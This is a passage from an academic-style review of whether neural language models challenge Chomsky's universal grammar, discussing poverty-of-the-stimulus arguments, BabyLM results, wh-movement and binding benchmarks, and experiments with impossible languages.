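But step 4 is about learners in general, and Chomsky's claim is about children. Even if a language model can learn a language without innate grammar, children may still need it. Piantadosi's wording became slightly more careful between draft and publication. In the draft's abstract, he wrote that models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness, but in the abstract of the published *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), he wrote only "strong claims".

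Piantadosi supports step 5 with an example from physics. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance *r* or to its square. One equation covers both possibilities:

$$F(r,\alpha) = \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{r} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\frac{1}{r^2}$$

If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, they support the inverse-square law, so fitting a number is a way to choose between two theories. Piantadosi thinks that training a language model similarly chooses from an enormous space of theories, although the chosen theory is hard to identify from billions of weights.

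Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the physicist already had two hypotheses from classical mechanics and used the fitting only to choose between them. They offer a better comparison. Neural networks can predict the paths of three bodies that attract one another, a problem for which physicists have no general formula, but nobody wants to replace the theory of gravity with those networks. A trained model may well contain a theory of English, but someone still has to extract it.

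Rawski and Baumont made a logical objection. If models worked as people do, they would behave as people do, but it doesn't follow from their behaving like people that they work like people. Piantadosi answers that scientific arguments are rarely deductive, and that a theory becomes more probable when its predictions come true. He is right, but Bayes' rule also limits how much more probable it becomes:

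$$\frac{P(\text{same} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{same})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

Suppose a language model that works as people do would certainly pass some test of grammar, and one that works differently would pass nine times out of ten. These figures are invented. A pass would then multiply the odds that the model works as people do by 1/0.9, or only about 1.11.

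Kodner and colleagues found that a model can pass some popular grammar tests without knowing the rules being tested. In two-thirds of the subject-verb agreement pairs in BLiMP, the subject is right next to the verb. In the remaining third, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", a model could get every answer right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. Another collection, Zorro, has a set of pairs for the rule about words like "himself" in which only the grammatical sentences contain the letters "ing".

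### Data, explanation and likelihood

The most obvious difference between models and children is how much language they need. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, calculate that a person who heard 30,000 words a day would need about 730 years to hear as much as GPT-2 received, and over 800,000 years to match one of Meta's Llama models. Piantadosi replies that most of this text teaches models about the world. He cites a study in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words had already learned most grammatical features. Kodner and colleagues distrust that result because it relied partly on BLiMP. (Experiments on child-sized amounts of text address the question directly.)

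The amount of training data matters more for some nativist arguments than for others. A model that learns grammar from trillions of words is a fair counterexample to the claim that no unrestricted learner could ever get grammar from examples, but it doesn't address the poverty of the stimulus argument, which was always about what children could learn from the sentences they actually hear.

Kodner and colleagues also object that prediction is not explanation. Ptolemy's followers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, kept adding circles to the planets' orbits until their predictions were better than those of Copernicus's first sun-centred theory. A table of probabilities for "walk" and "walks" doesn't explain what is wrong with "I say she walk", whereas a minimalist can explain that the verb has to copy the person and number of its subject. Minimalist theory also predicts that no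 language makes its verbs agree with whatever noun comes third in the sentence.

Piantadosi answers that some systems, such as the stock market, may have no theory simple enough for people to grasp, and that language could be one of them. He also complains that Chomsky's explanations stop early. Berwick and Chomsky say that humans have Merge because it is the minimal operation, but they don't compare it with other operations that someone might call minimal. This is a fair criticism of minimalism, but it doesn't make the models any more explanatory. Experiments could do that. If removing part of a network, or one kind of sentence from its training text, stops it from learning agreement, researchers have begun to explain how it learned agreement.

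Another difficulty is that a sentence can be unlikely and still correct. Ziv and colleagues object that a model gives only probabilities and doesn't separately indicate whether a sentence is correct, although they accept that researchers may eventually find a representation of correctness inside the network.

Fox and Katzir object that a model has no competence apart from its performance. They see no reason to think that more time would change how a model handles a sentence like "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". This is reasonable for a network that only outputs next-word probabilities, but it is out of date for current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and often do better when they write more of them.

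### Are transformers neutral?

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that can directly use any earlier word in a long stretch of text when they predict the next one. Piantadosi calls them "relatively unconstrained", and their success is evidence against UG only if this is roughly true. If a transformer had a strong built-in preference for the grammars of human languages, its success would support Chomsky.

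Kodner and colleagues argue that the design of these networks influences what they learn, since engineers would otherwise have little reason to spend so much time adjusting it. They cite an experiment by Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni, who trained several kinds of network on a few examples that fitted both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. Transformers generalised as if they had learned the hierarchical rule, while convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, generalised as if they had learned the linear one. Because the examples were the same, the difference must come from the networks.

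In *No such thing as a general learner* (2024), Emmanuel Chemla and Ryan Nefdt make a more general argument, based on the two processes that optimise a language model. Training adjusts the model's weights, and people usually compare it to a child's learning. But before that, engineers tried many designs and kept the ones that worked, which is more like natural selection. Even an untrained transformer comes from a long search for designs that learn well from text, so it would be odd to call it a blank slate. Chemla and Nefdt conclude that it is hard to infer how much innate bias humans have from either the successes or the failures of models.

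A network flexible enough to learn almost anything can still have a useful bias. As networks grow, their errors on new data first fall and then rise, but researchers found in the late 2010s that errors fall again once the network is large enough to memorise all its examples. Statisticians had expected a learner with too many adjustable numbers to do badly on new data because it would memorise its examples, noise included. Futrell and Mahowald explain the second fall by a soft preference for simple solutions, which probably comes from the way training adjusts the weights. The network could represent the bad generalisations, but training tends not to lead it to them.

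The same preference can favour hierarchical rules. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on English-like text in which the subject always stood next to its verb, so "agree with the subject" and "agree with the nearest noun" fitted the text equally well. The trained models then gave a higher probability to "The key to the cabinets is on the table" than to the version with "are".

These results also weaken Chomsky's old argument that a child can't learn the values of 10⁹ parameters in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, which would mean learning ten per second. Piantadosi answers that a learner doesn't have to set them one at a time, because a single sentence can change millions of them.

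Kodner and colleagues ask what the biases of a successful network are, if not a form of UG. Whether they count as UG depends on whether they are specific to language. Futrell and Mahowald argue that they aren't, since the networks can learn many other things, and engineers do use transformers for images and proteins. But engineers first designed transformers for translation, so parts of the design may suit language in particular. Transformers do have biases, then, but their success is evidence that a learner can acquire a lot of grammar with fairly general ones.

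### Models as proxies

Someone could agree that a transformer is a poor theory of the human mind and still use it to argue against UG. Ziv and colleagues explain how. Suppose children are linguistically neutral learners of some kind, quite unlike transformers. It is hard to work out what such a learner would acquire from a given set of sentences, so researchers train a transformer on those sentences instead. If the transformer learns a rule, the neutral learner probably could too, and the poverty of the stimulus argument for that rule becomes weaker. If it fails, the argument becomes stronger.

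Ziv and colleagues test this view and conclude that models currently give it no support. On three patterns involving questions, only the largest of their eight models usually preferred the grammatical sentence. One pair was the grammatical "Which boy did you say that Kim hated and that Mary loved yesterday?" and the ungrammatical version with "loved Ann yesterday". The scoring was generous, since even a tiny preference for the grammatical sentence counted as a success.

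This reasoning works better for successes than for failures. If a transformer learns a pattern, children can learn it too, as long as they learn at least as well as a transformer does, and they clearly need less text. A transformer's failure is evidence about the neutral learner only if that learner would do no better, and a small transformer may fail simply because current training methods waste data. Ziv and colleagues allow for this by including GPT-2 and BERT, which were trained on centuries' worth of text and still failed. They also mention that newer versions of ChatGPT seem to handle one of the three patterns, perhaps because their training text includes papers about it.

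Their best point is that nobody who relies on the proxy argument has said what the neutral learner is. Until someone does, the argument's defenders can count any success of a transformer as evidence about the neutral learner while dismissing any failure as specific to transformers.

### The case for ignoring models

In "The False Promise of ChatGPT" (*New York Times*, March 2023), Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that programs like ChatGPT might be useful in some narrow domains but work very differently from the way people reason and use language. One of their reasons was that a program that learns possible and impossible languages equally easily can't explain why human languages are as they are. In an exchange that Piantadosi quotes, Chomsky compared the models to a physicist whose theory is "Anything goes", which allows impossible laws of nature as well as the actual ones.

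Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call the models "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic and analyse strings of words, while human language depends on an internal system that generates hierarchical structures. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries, say that this confuses what a system learns from with what it can represent. Children also receive strings of sounds, and nobody infers that they can represent only sounds. Probabilities don't exclude hierarchy either, since the phrase-structure grammars in Horning's proof were both probabilistic and hierarchical.

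A better argument for ignoring the models is that they may do the same job as people in a different way. Kodner and colleagues observe that nobody studies jet engines to find out how birds fly. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, uses the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the hardware that carries them out. He thinks the claim that language models are cognitive models is clearly wrong for the hardware, poorly motivated for the steps, and problematic even for what they compute. He still considers them good candidates for use as tools.

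Futrell and Mahowald answer with a principle from research on vision: harder problems have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard problem are more likely to resemble each other. Networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, followed by stages that resemble later stages of vision in primates. Resnik doubts that the principle applies to language, because language divides into very distinct subproblems, each of which might have several solutions. The principle gives researchers a reason to look for similarities between models and brains, but it doesn't show that those similarities exist.

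If language models are irrelevant to human language, their failures are as irrelevant as their successes, yet critics regularly cite the failures. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) avoid this inconsistency in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* by treating the models as candidate theories and arguing that the evidence has refuted them.

### Understanding a sentence and explaining it

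Critics of language models have also made predictions, some of which have failed. In 2011 Berwick, Chomsky and others doubted that recurrent networks, the main type before transformers, could ever do much better than a model that uses only pairs of adjacent words. By 2016 such networks were beginning to get subject-verb agreement right.

The *New York Times* essay used the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that other people can't talk to John. The essay suggested that a program might well take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Piantadosi reports that the models of 2023 already got it right, and current ones do too. The example is well known among linguists, so a model's training text could have included the explanation, and new sentences of the same form are a better test.

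The essay based this prediction on the claim that these programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax, which is no longer true either. *Large Linguistic Models* (Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes, 2025) tested how well several models could analyse language as a linguist would. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than the others at drawing syntactic trees, even for sentences with clauses nested in the middle, and at working out the sound rules of invented languages.

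But the essay's reasoning was doubtful even before o1. Most English speakers understand "too stubborn to talk to" but can't explain its syntax. If people can know a rule without being able to explain it, the same should be true of models. Conversely, a model might draw good trees because its training data included syntax textbooks, and its trees would then be little evidence of how it produces ordinary sentences.

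This affects how much weight to put on tests that simply ask a model about grammar. Elliot Murphy and colleagues asked models to pretend that "glart" could mean both a kind of alien and the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. They took the models' failures as a sign that models don't infer grammar as people do. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, say they weren't sure of the answer themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and added that it might change if the verb arranged its subject and object differently from English "please". Futrell and Mahowald don't count this as proof that the model has grammar, since a model may use an entirely different system to answer such questions from the one it uses to produce normal text. By the same reasoning, the earlier failures didn't prove that models lack it.

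Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks that linguists may have to give up some long-held ideas about how to test knowledge of language. That seems likely, because someone designing a test for people can assume that whoever passes it has a human mind, and that assumption is in dispute here.

### Models as tools

Futrell and Mahowald illustrate their position with a thought experiment about c-command. One phrase c-commands another if Merge has joined it directly to something that is, or contains, the other phrase. Linguists use this relation to explain, for example, which noun "herself" can refer to. Suppose researchers found a single unit in a network whose value was positive whenever one word in a pair c-commanded the other, and negative otherwise. They would learn that the relation is useful for predicting English, that a network can learn it with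 little bias specific to language, and how a system of simple connected units might represent it.

Researchers would have learned much less from finding no sign of c-command in a model. They might have searched in the wrong way, models might manage without c-command although people need it, or people might not need it either.

Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues found that a language model represents being a grammatical subject as a matter of degree. In the model, the subjects of passive sentences were less subject-like than those of active sentences with an object. A linguist can take this as a reason to consider theories in which "subject" is a graded category, and then test those theories on people.

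Researchers who accept language models as tools still disagree about which theory of language the models support. Futrell and Mahowald think they strengthen the case for usage-based theories, because connectionists of the 1980s expected something like this to work and generative linguists did not. In another commentary, R. Thomas McCoy points out that models may succeed because they have learned the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible, and say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if a learner with few biases arrived at those structures.

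Bjarki Ármannsson, Iris Edda Nowenstein and Einar Freyr Sigurðsson make the more practical objection, in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, that nearly all the evidence comes from English. They tested models on an Icelandic pattern in which an adjective must agree in gender with the noun after it, and the models often preferred agreement with the subject. Native speakers accepted 99% of the grammatical sentences and 0.3% of the ungrammatical ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. These were the leading models of 2024, so newer ones may do better. But Icelandic children seem to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic corpus online has about 2.6 billion.

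## Can neural networks learn grammar from a child's amount of language?

Yang and colleagues compare three estimates of how many words a child hears by age five. Hart and Risley's figures imply 15 to 55 million, a study of all-day recordings gives 10 to 35 million, and Michael Frank estimates 6 to 60 million. Lan and colleagues convert a model's training text into years of childhood at the rate Ziv and colleagues used, about 11 million words a year, or 55 million by age five. That is near the top of the range, so if anything the conversion understates how many years' worth of language the models were trained on.

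| Training text | Size (tokens) | Time a child would need |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children, from the CHILDES archive | 8.6 million | 10 months |
| Part of English Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2's | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3's | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-j's | 402 billion | 36,540 years |

Current LLMs typically learn from trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), and a child would need about 91,000 years to hear each trillion. To test the poverty of the stimulus argument, researchers need models trained on amounts of text closer to those in the first two rows.

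Children and networks also differ in ways that word counts don't measure. A child hears intonation and may see someone point at a dog while saying "dog", but a network trained only on text gets neither. Blind children still learn to talk, so sight can't be essential. On the other hand, a network usually goes through its text several times, while a child hears most sentences once.

### Early tests on questions

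In 2018 Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen trained recurrent networks to turn statements into yes/no questions in a small fragment of English. The training questions fitted both of the rules that Chomsky contrasted. The researchers then tested the networks on statements with a relative clause in the subject, for which the two rules produce different questions. Some network designs tended to move the correct auxiliary to the front, and did so more often when verbs agreed with their subjects. In 2020 the same researchers tried more designs and a second task. Every feature they varied made some difference, but only building the tree structure of sentences into the network favoured the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

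Like Kharitonov and Chaabouni's experiment, these results illustrate the argument's fourth step, since networks given the same examples learned different rules. But the fragment was tiny, and the results don't show what could be learned from a child's real input.

In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues studied that question by training transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a built-in memory) on CHILDES transcripts of speech to children. Both kinds of network predicted this speech well, but their behaviour on questions fitted the wrong, linear rule better than the right one. This supports the second premise, that the input doesn't determine which rule to learn, at least for learners with only these networks' biases.

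This evidence for universal grammar is not conclusive. The networks learned from only as much language as a child hears in ten months, but the children in the Jabba experiment were at least three years old. The networks also had only the words, whereas a child who hears "Is the dog that is in the corner hungry?" can often work out what the speaker wants to know. Yang and colleagues list later experiments in which networks did better on questions after researchers added information about meaning, trained them for longer or changed the training task. Most of these experiments used artificial sentences.

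### What the BabyLM competitions found

Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The organisers supply a corpus of speech to children, other conversation, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles. Teams may use their own text instead.

In the first round of the BabyLM Challenge, the best entries outperformed leading LLMs on tests of grammar. They did so by using new training techniques and making many passes through the text. Methods modelled on child development, such as starting with easy sentences, helped less. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains that repeated passes did not generally count as using more text. Wilcox (2025) argues that the trend towards ever larger models limits their use in psycholinguistics, and that researchers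 should focus on models that learn from realistic amounts of text.

After the 2024 round again favoured teams with more computing power, the organisers limited training to about ten passes through the training data. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Some of the 32 entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs. But progress had slowed, and in the 100-million-word track the best new entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by a version of the 2024 winner retrained as a baseline.

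On a test of everyday knowledge, the same models scored only a few points above the 50% expected from guessing. This fits Piantadosi's argument, in reply to complaints about how much data LLMs need, that most of their training text teaches them facts rather than grammar.

For the fourth round, in 2026, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese from 100 million words in total. They dropped the separate tracks for models that also learn from images or from a teacher model. Few teams had entered, no image model had beaten the baselines, and no model with a teacher had beaten the best text-only ones. By 6 May 2026 the best scores on minimal pairs in the three languages were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). That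 paper's own model, trained only on French, got 85.97% on a Quebec French test. (The tests contain different constructions, so this doesn't make French easier.)

The evidence is mixed on whether speech to children, which parents adapt to the listener, is the best training text. A small model called BabyBERTa, trained on 5 million words of such speech, equalled a standard model trained on 30 billion words, but the test was Zorro, one of the collections in which Kodner and colleagues found shortcuts. In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. It scored 56% on BLiMP, against 72% for a baseline model, but was better than the baseline at telling a child's actual reply from a random one, at 64% against 58%.

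BabyLM models learn more than the regular core of grammar. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found that models entered in the 2024 round had learned a variety of constructions, including hard ones, as one would expect from Goldberg's construction grammar.

The competitions challenge the second premise by showing how much a network can learn from 100 million words, but they don't refute it. At Lan and colleagues' rate, a child needs about nine years to hear that many words, and a network can score 80% on BLiMP and still fail on the constructions nativists care about. Two other groups of researchers have therefore tested those constructions separately.

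### The dispute over wh-movement

Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy (2024) asked whether networks learn which gaps go with which fillers, and whether they learn that islands are closed. Their measure compares surprisal with and without a filler. After "I know who you talked with", a gap should be less surprising than after "I know that you talked with". Inside an island the filler should make much less difference, because no gap belongs there. Lan and colleagues give this example of a gap in an island, after "whether":

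- Bad: I know who the question whether jumped surprised Mary yesterday.

The comparison with "that" matters because "whether jumped" would be surprising in almost any sentence. Wilcox and colleagues found that networks, including an LSTM trained on only 90 million words of Wikipedia, passed these tests on a range of islands. They concluded that a learner with no bias towards human language could acquire the rules for wh-movement (the movement of words like "who" to the front of a clause), so the poverty of the stimulus argument fails for those rules.

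Lan and colleagues replied that these were the easy cases. In some sentences a gap inside an island becomes acceptable because there is a second gap elsewhere. Linguists call the gap in the island a parasitic gap:

- Bad: I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon.
- Good: I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon.

In the good sentence, John is talking to someone, and his talking to that person will annoy them. "Who" fills two gaps, one after "talking to" and one after "annoy". The first gap is inside the subject, which is an island, and is acceptable only because of the second.

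The other construction is across-the-board movement. When "and" joins two phrases, a filler can't normally have a gap in just one of them:

- Bad: I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon.
- Good: I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.

A learner who has learned only that each filler needs a gap will get both pairs wrong. When the learner reaches "annoy", "who" already has its gap, so "you" seems like the better next word.

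Lan and colleagues generated thousands of sentences for each construction and tested seven models. On the direct test, a model passed if it gave "soon" a higher probability than "you", by any margin. GPT-3 passed on 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sentences and 71.6% of the across-the-board sentences. No other model scored above 18.1% on the first or 30.1% on the second.

Perhaps the models know the pattern but "you" is simply a very common word after "annoy". To allow for this, Lan and colleagues defined a model's preference for a gap as

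$$\Delta = \text{surprisal(you)} - \text{surprisal(soon)}$$

and counted a success whenever Δ was higher after "who" than after "that". Suppose "you" costs 3 bits and "soon" 8 bits in the sentence with "who", so Δ is −5. In the matching sentence, "I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy", they cost 2 and 10 bits, so Δ is −8. (The figures are invented.) The model fails the direct test, because it prefers "you", but passes the relative one, because "who" has moved it in the right direction.

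Most models did better on the relative test, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J, each trained on more than 10,000 years' worth of text, reached convincing scores. GPT-2 stayed below 80%. The transformer trained on Wikipedia scored 14.4% on parasitic gaps, far worse than guessing, perhaps because it had learned that each filler goes with only one gap.

Failure could still be the network's fault and not the text's. So Lan and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia transformer after adding 200 sentences made from templates, slightly simpler than the test sentences:

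| Wikipedia transformer | Original text | With added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct test | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, relative test | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, direct test | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, relative test | 56.7% | 97.2% |

They tentatively infer that the network could learn the constructions but that Wikipedia had too little evidence for them. If they are right, and if a neutral learner would do no better, children must rely on something besides the language they hear.

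The experiment is clever, but the inference is weaker than it looks. The added sentences begin "I know who John", like the test sentences, and share much of their vocabulary. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a network could pass the relative test just by associating "who" with a later "soon". They also retrained the network only once, so chance could have affected the size of the improvement. If the improvement is real, 200 added sentences among several million were enough to produce it. That is a small number for a child to hear while growing up, but counts like Legate and Yang's are needed to find out whether children hear that many.

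*Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a post on a reading group's blog, raises the general problem that, when models are used as proxies, a weak learner's failure is not evidence about a stronger one. The retraining partly answers this by showing that the network was not simply incapable, but it doesn't show how much a better learner could have learned from the original text.

The third premise matters here too, because Lan and colleagues compare the models with a few years of childhood but don't say when children master parasitic gaps. If people master them only at fifteen, they have heard perhaps 165 million words by then. GPT-2 was trained on about fifty times as many, so its modest scores would still count against it, but the comparison with the CHILDES models would be unfair.

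Newer models do better on simple islands. GPT-5.4 got over 90% on every part of Yang and colleagues' test, which includes three kinds of island but neither of Lan and colleagues' constructions. Even if the newest models scored well on those two constructions, that would not show that a child's amount of text is enough to learn them.

### PoSH-Bench

Yang and colleagues designed their test, PoSH-Bench (February 2026), around the cases that nativists use most. It has 4,500 minimal pairs covering yes/no questions, islands, "wanna" and binding. Binding concerns words like "herself", which must refer to something nearby in the structure of the sentence:

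- Good: The boy said the girl likes herself.
- Bad: The boy said the girl likes himself.

A noun has to be more than nearby for "himself" or "herself" to refer to it. In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", "himself" refers to the dad, and "herself" would be wrong even though "the girl" is close by.

They trained transformers, LSTMs and 5-gram models (which predict each word from the previous four) on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words. About three-quarters of the text in the smaller sets is transcribed speech. Some of the rest consists of simple stories written by AI, so it may carry traces of a much larger model's grammar. They removed sentences from the three smaller sets if they directly revealed the right rule for questions (about 0.2% of the total) or binding (about 0.07%). They then compared models trained on these sets with models trained on sets of equal size that included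 such sentences.

This is the percentage of pairs for which each model preferred the grammatical sentence. The 10-million-word models had no direct evidence:

| | 5-gram, 10 million | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 100 million | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 58 | 68 | 82 | 95 |
| Questions | 61 | 56 | 52 | 79 |
| Binding | 45 | 53 | 73 | 78 |
| "Wanna" | 77 | 78 | 92 | 44 |

The transformer was above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, as Yang and colleagues emphasise. But with thousands of pairs, a score of 53% can be statistically significant and still be only slightly better than guessing. The 5-gram model did about as well as the transformer on "wanna", where the whole of "Who do you wanna laugh" fits within its five-word limit, and better on questions. So at 10 million words, only the island scores are good evidence that the transformer had learned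 more than short word sequences.

With more text the transformer clearly learned about binding, while the 5-gram model stayed below 50%. The transformer's score on questions, Chomsky's original example, went down with more data and ended no better than guessing. GPT-2's 79% shows that the same design can do much better on questions with vastly more text. (GPT-2 did badly on "wanna" probably because people seldom write it.)

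Removing the direct evidence had no consistent effect. On binding, the transformer trained on 50 million words got 65% without the crucial sentences and 62% with them. This supports the empiricists' claim that indirect evidence can be enough, which weakens the second premise. The comparison shows very little for questions, because the transformer barely learned the rule either way.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on Wikipedia to see whether more complex text helps. They write that the child-like text was better for binding, questions and "wanna". But in their own results, both the transformers and the LSTMs did better on questions when trained on Wikipedia, at every size.

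#### Three added biases

If general learners fall short, the obvious next step is to give them a bias and see whether it helps. Yang and colleagues tried three with a small transformer and 10 million words:

- They first trained it on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket eventually closes, so that it would be used to long-distance dependencies before it met any English.
- They adjusted its attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words, to follow the distances between words in a dependency tree.
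- They made it favour recent words at first and gradually relaxed the restriction, to imitate a child's growing memory. This is a version of Newport's "less is more".

The dependency trees helped most on broad tests such as BLiMP, and the growing memory came second. On PoSH-Bench, the gains were small and uneven. Dependency trees helped with questions and binding, and brackets combined with growing memory helped with islands. No single bias closed the gap with children.

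This is evidence against the view that a preference for hierarchy would be enough. The argument's fourth step is that children have some bias, and these were three reasonable candidates, one of which was given explicit syntactic trees. But Yang and colleagues tried only one version of each, with little text, so another way of building in the same bias might work better.

#### Children's learning curves

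For comparison, Yang and colleagues collected children's scores from older experiments:

| | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Islands: "after" clauses and the like | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Islands: relative clauses and the like | 55% (3–4) | 93% (4–5) |
| Questions | 38% (3;2–4;7) | 80% (4;7–5;11) |
| Binding | 58% (4–4;6) | 89% (6–6;6) |

Children improve rapidly within a year or two. They score about 90% on binding at age six, while the transformer scored 73% after training on 100 million words, more than a six-year-old is likely to have heard.

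The percentages are not directly comparable, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Children had to produce questions or act out sentences, while the model only had to pick the better of two sentences. A child who gets 38% of questions right when speaking freely may know more than a model that picks correctly 52% of the time, so the gap on questions is, if anything, wider than the figures suggest. This supports the third premise, that children do arrive at these rules, but it doesn't show whether they do so because of a bias specific to language.

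### Putting a prior into a network

McCoy and Thomas Griffiths proposed a different way to give a network a bias in 2025. Bayesian learners like the one Perfors and colleagues built can learn from few examples because they begin with a prior, a preference for some grammars over others. But they struggle with large amounts of real text, which networks handle easily. McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer the prior from one to the other, a step they call distillation. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*, describe the procedure:

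1. A Bayesian model generates an artificial language. It builds languages from a few formal operations and favours those with short definitions.
2. A copy of an LSTM trains on some strings from this language.
3. The program tests the copy on other strings from the same language, then adjusts the original network's starting weights so that the next copy will learn better.
4. This repeats for 25,000 languages.

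The resulting starting weights let the network learn a new language of this kind quickly. McCoy and Griffiths reported that it learned 56 artificial languages about as well as a Bayesian learner did, often from very few examples, and that it could also learn aspects of English syntax from ordinary sentences. If the method works, one concrete version of the bias in the argument's fourth step would be a preference for short descriptions, which is far more general than a list of principles and parameters.

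Well and colleagues deny that the network has acquired a prior, because a Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas this network starts with useful initial weights and then trains in the usual way. McCoy and Griffiths trained it on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 more, its predictions on new strings got worse as it memorised the training examples.

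They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In one language, each string is some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After training on 1,000 examples with up to 16 of each letter, the network had a perfect score, but it correctly predicted the end of the string only for strings with up to 38 of each letter. The Bayesian learner had found the rule, so it would be correct for strings of any length.

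This criticism of the claim about priors seems right, but it matters less for a theory of how children learn to talk. The network handled strings more than twice as long as any it had seen, and people hardly ever nest clauses three deep, let alone 38. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that, instead of a prior, the starting weights might contain reusable mechanisms for particular kinds of pattern, which a small adjustment near the network's output can select and combine. A child born with something similar would already have parts of a grammar, which is closer to Chomsky's older picture than a mere preference for simplicity.

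Jeffrey Bowers objects to the claim about English. In *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, he says that the simulations don't show that language models can serve as models of children once they have something like UG, though he thinks this result would be important if correct. Bowers and Mitchell add that the distilled prior does not make the network much more data-efficient. Bowers makes the same complaint about earlier attempts to train models on a human amount of language, which in his view gave them far more data than children get and easier things to learn.

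Bowers concludes that networks need so much text because they lack innate linguistic priors. The gap between networks and children is real, and the PoSH-Bench results on questions and binding support this, but his explanation is less secure. Networks were once just as inefficient at learning Atari video games, where early systems needed weeks of play to reach human scores. By 2021, a system called EfficientZero could match a typical human player after two hours of play, using better general learning methods and no innate knowledge of the games. A similar improvement in language learning would close the gap without UG, though the BabyLM teams have not yet found one that works on the hard cases.

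## Do language models favour possible human languages over impossible ones?

If children have a bias that networks lack, networks ought to be able to learn languages that children can't. Chomsky and his co-authors made this complaint about ChatGPT in their 2023 essay, and other critics have built an argument on it:

1. UG makes some conceivable languages impossible for humans to acquire in the normal way.
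2. Language models learn those languages as easily as real ones.
3. So models lack whatever stops humans from acquiring them.
4. So the fact that a model can learn English says little about how children do it.

Bolhuis and colleagues assert the second premise without qualification, so a single impossible language that models reliably learn less easily than a real one would refute it. Bowers and Mitchell's argument needs only one impossible language that a model learns easily, because they treat models as theories of human language and would count such a model as a failed theory. The same results can therefore refute Bolhuis and colleagues' premise and still support Bowers and Mitchell's argument.

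### Impossible, unattested and implausible

In Chomsky's sense, an impossible language has rules that no child could acquire in the normal way, because universal grammar excludes them. A standard example is a language whose speakers negate a sentence by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is. An unattested language is one that no one is known to have spoken, for whatever reason. An implausible language goes against a strong tendency among the world's languages.

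Impossible languages are easy to confuse with merely unattested ones, because nobody speaks either. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, give the example of a version of English in which every sentence is said four times. Nobody speaks it, presumably because the repetition would be wasted effort. They reserve "impossible" for languages that violate innate biases specific to language. This excludes cases like the repeated English, but it also defines impossibility in terms of UG. If there is no UG, no language is impossible in this sense, though people might still be unable to learn some languages for other reasons, such as limited memory.

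Experimenters mostly get around this by choosing languages that both sides expect no child to acquire. (They don't always succeed, as the case of reversed English will show.)

### What happens when people learn impossible rules

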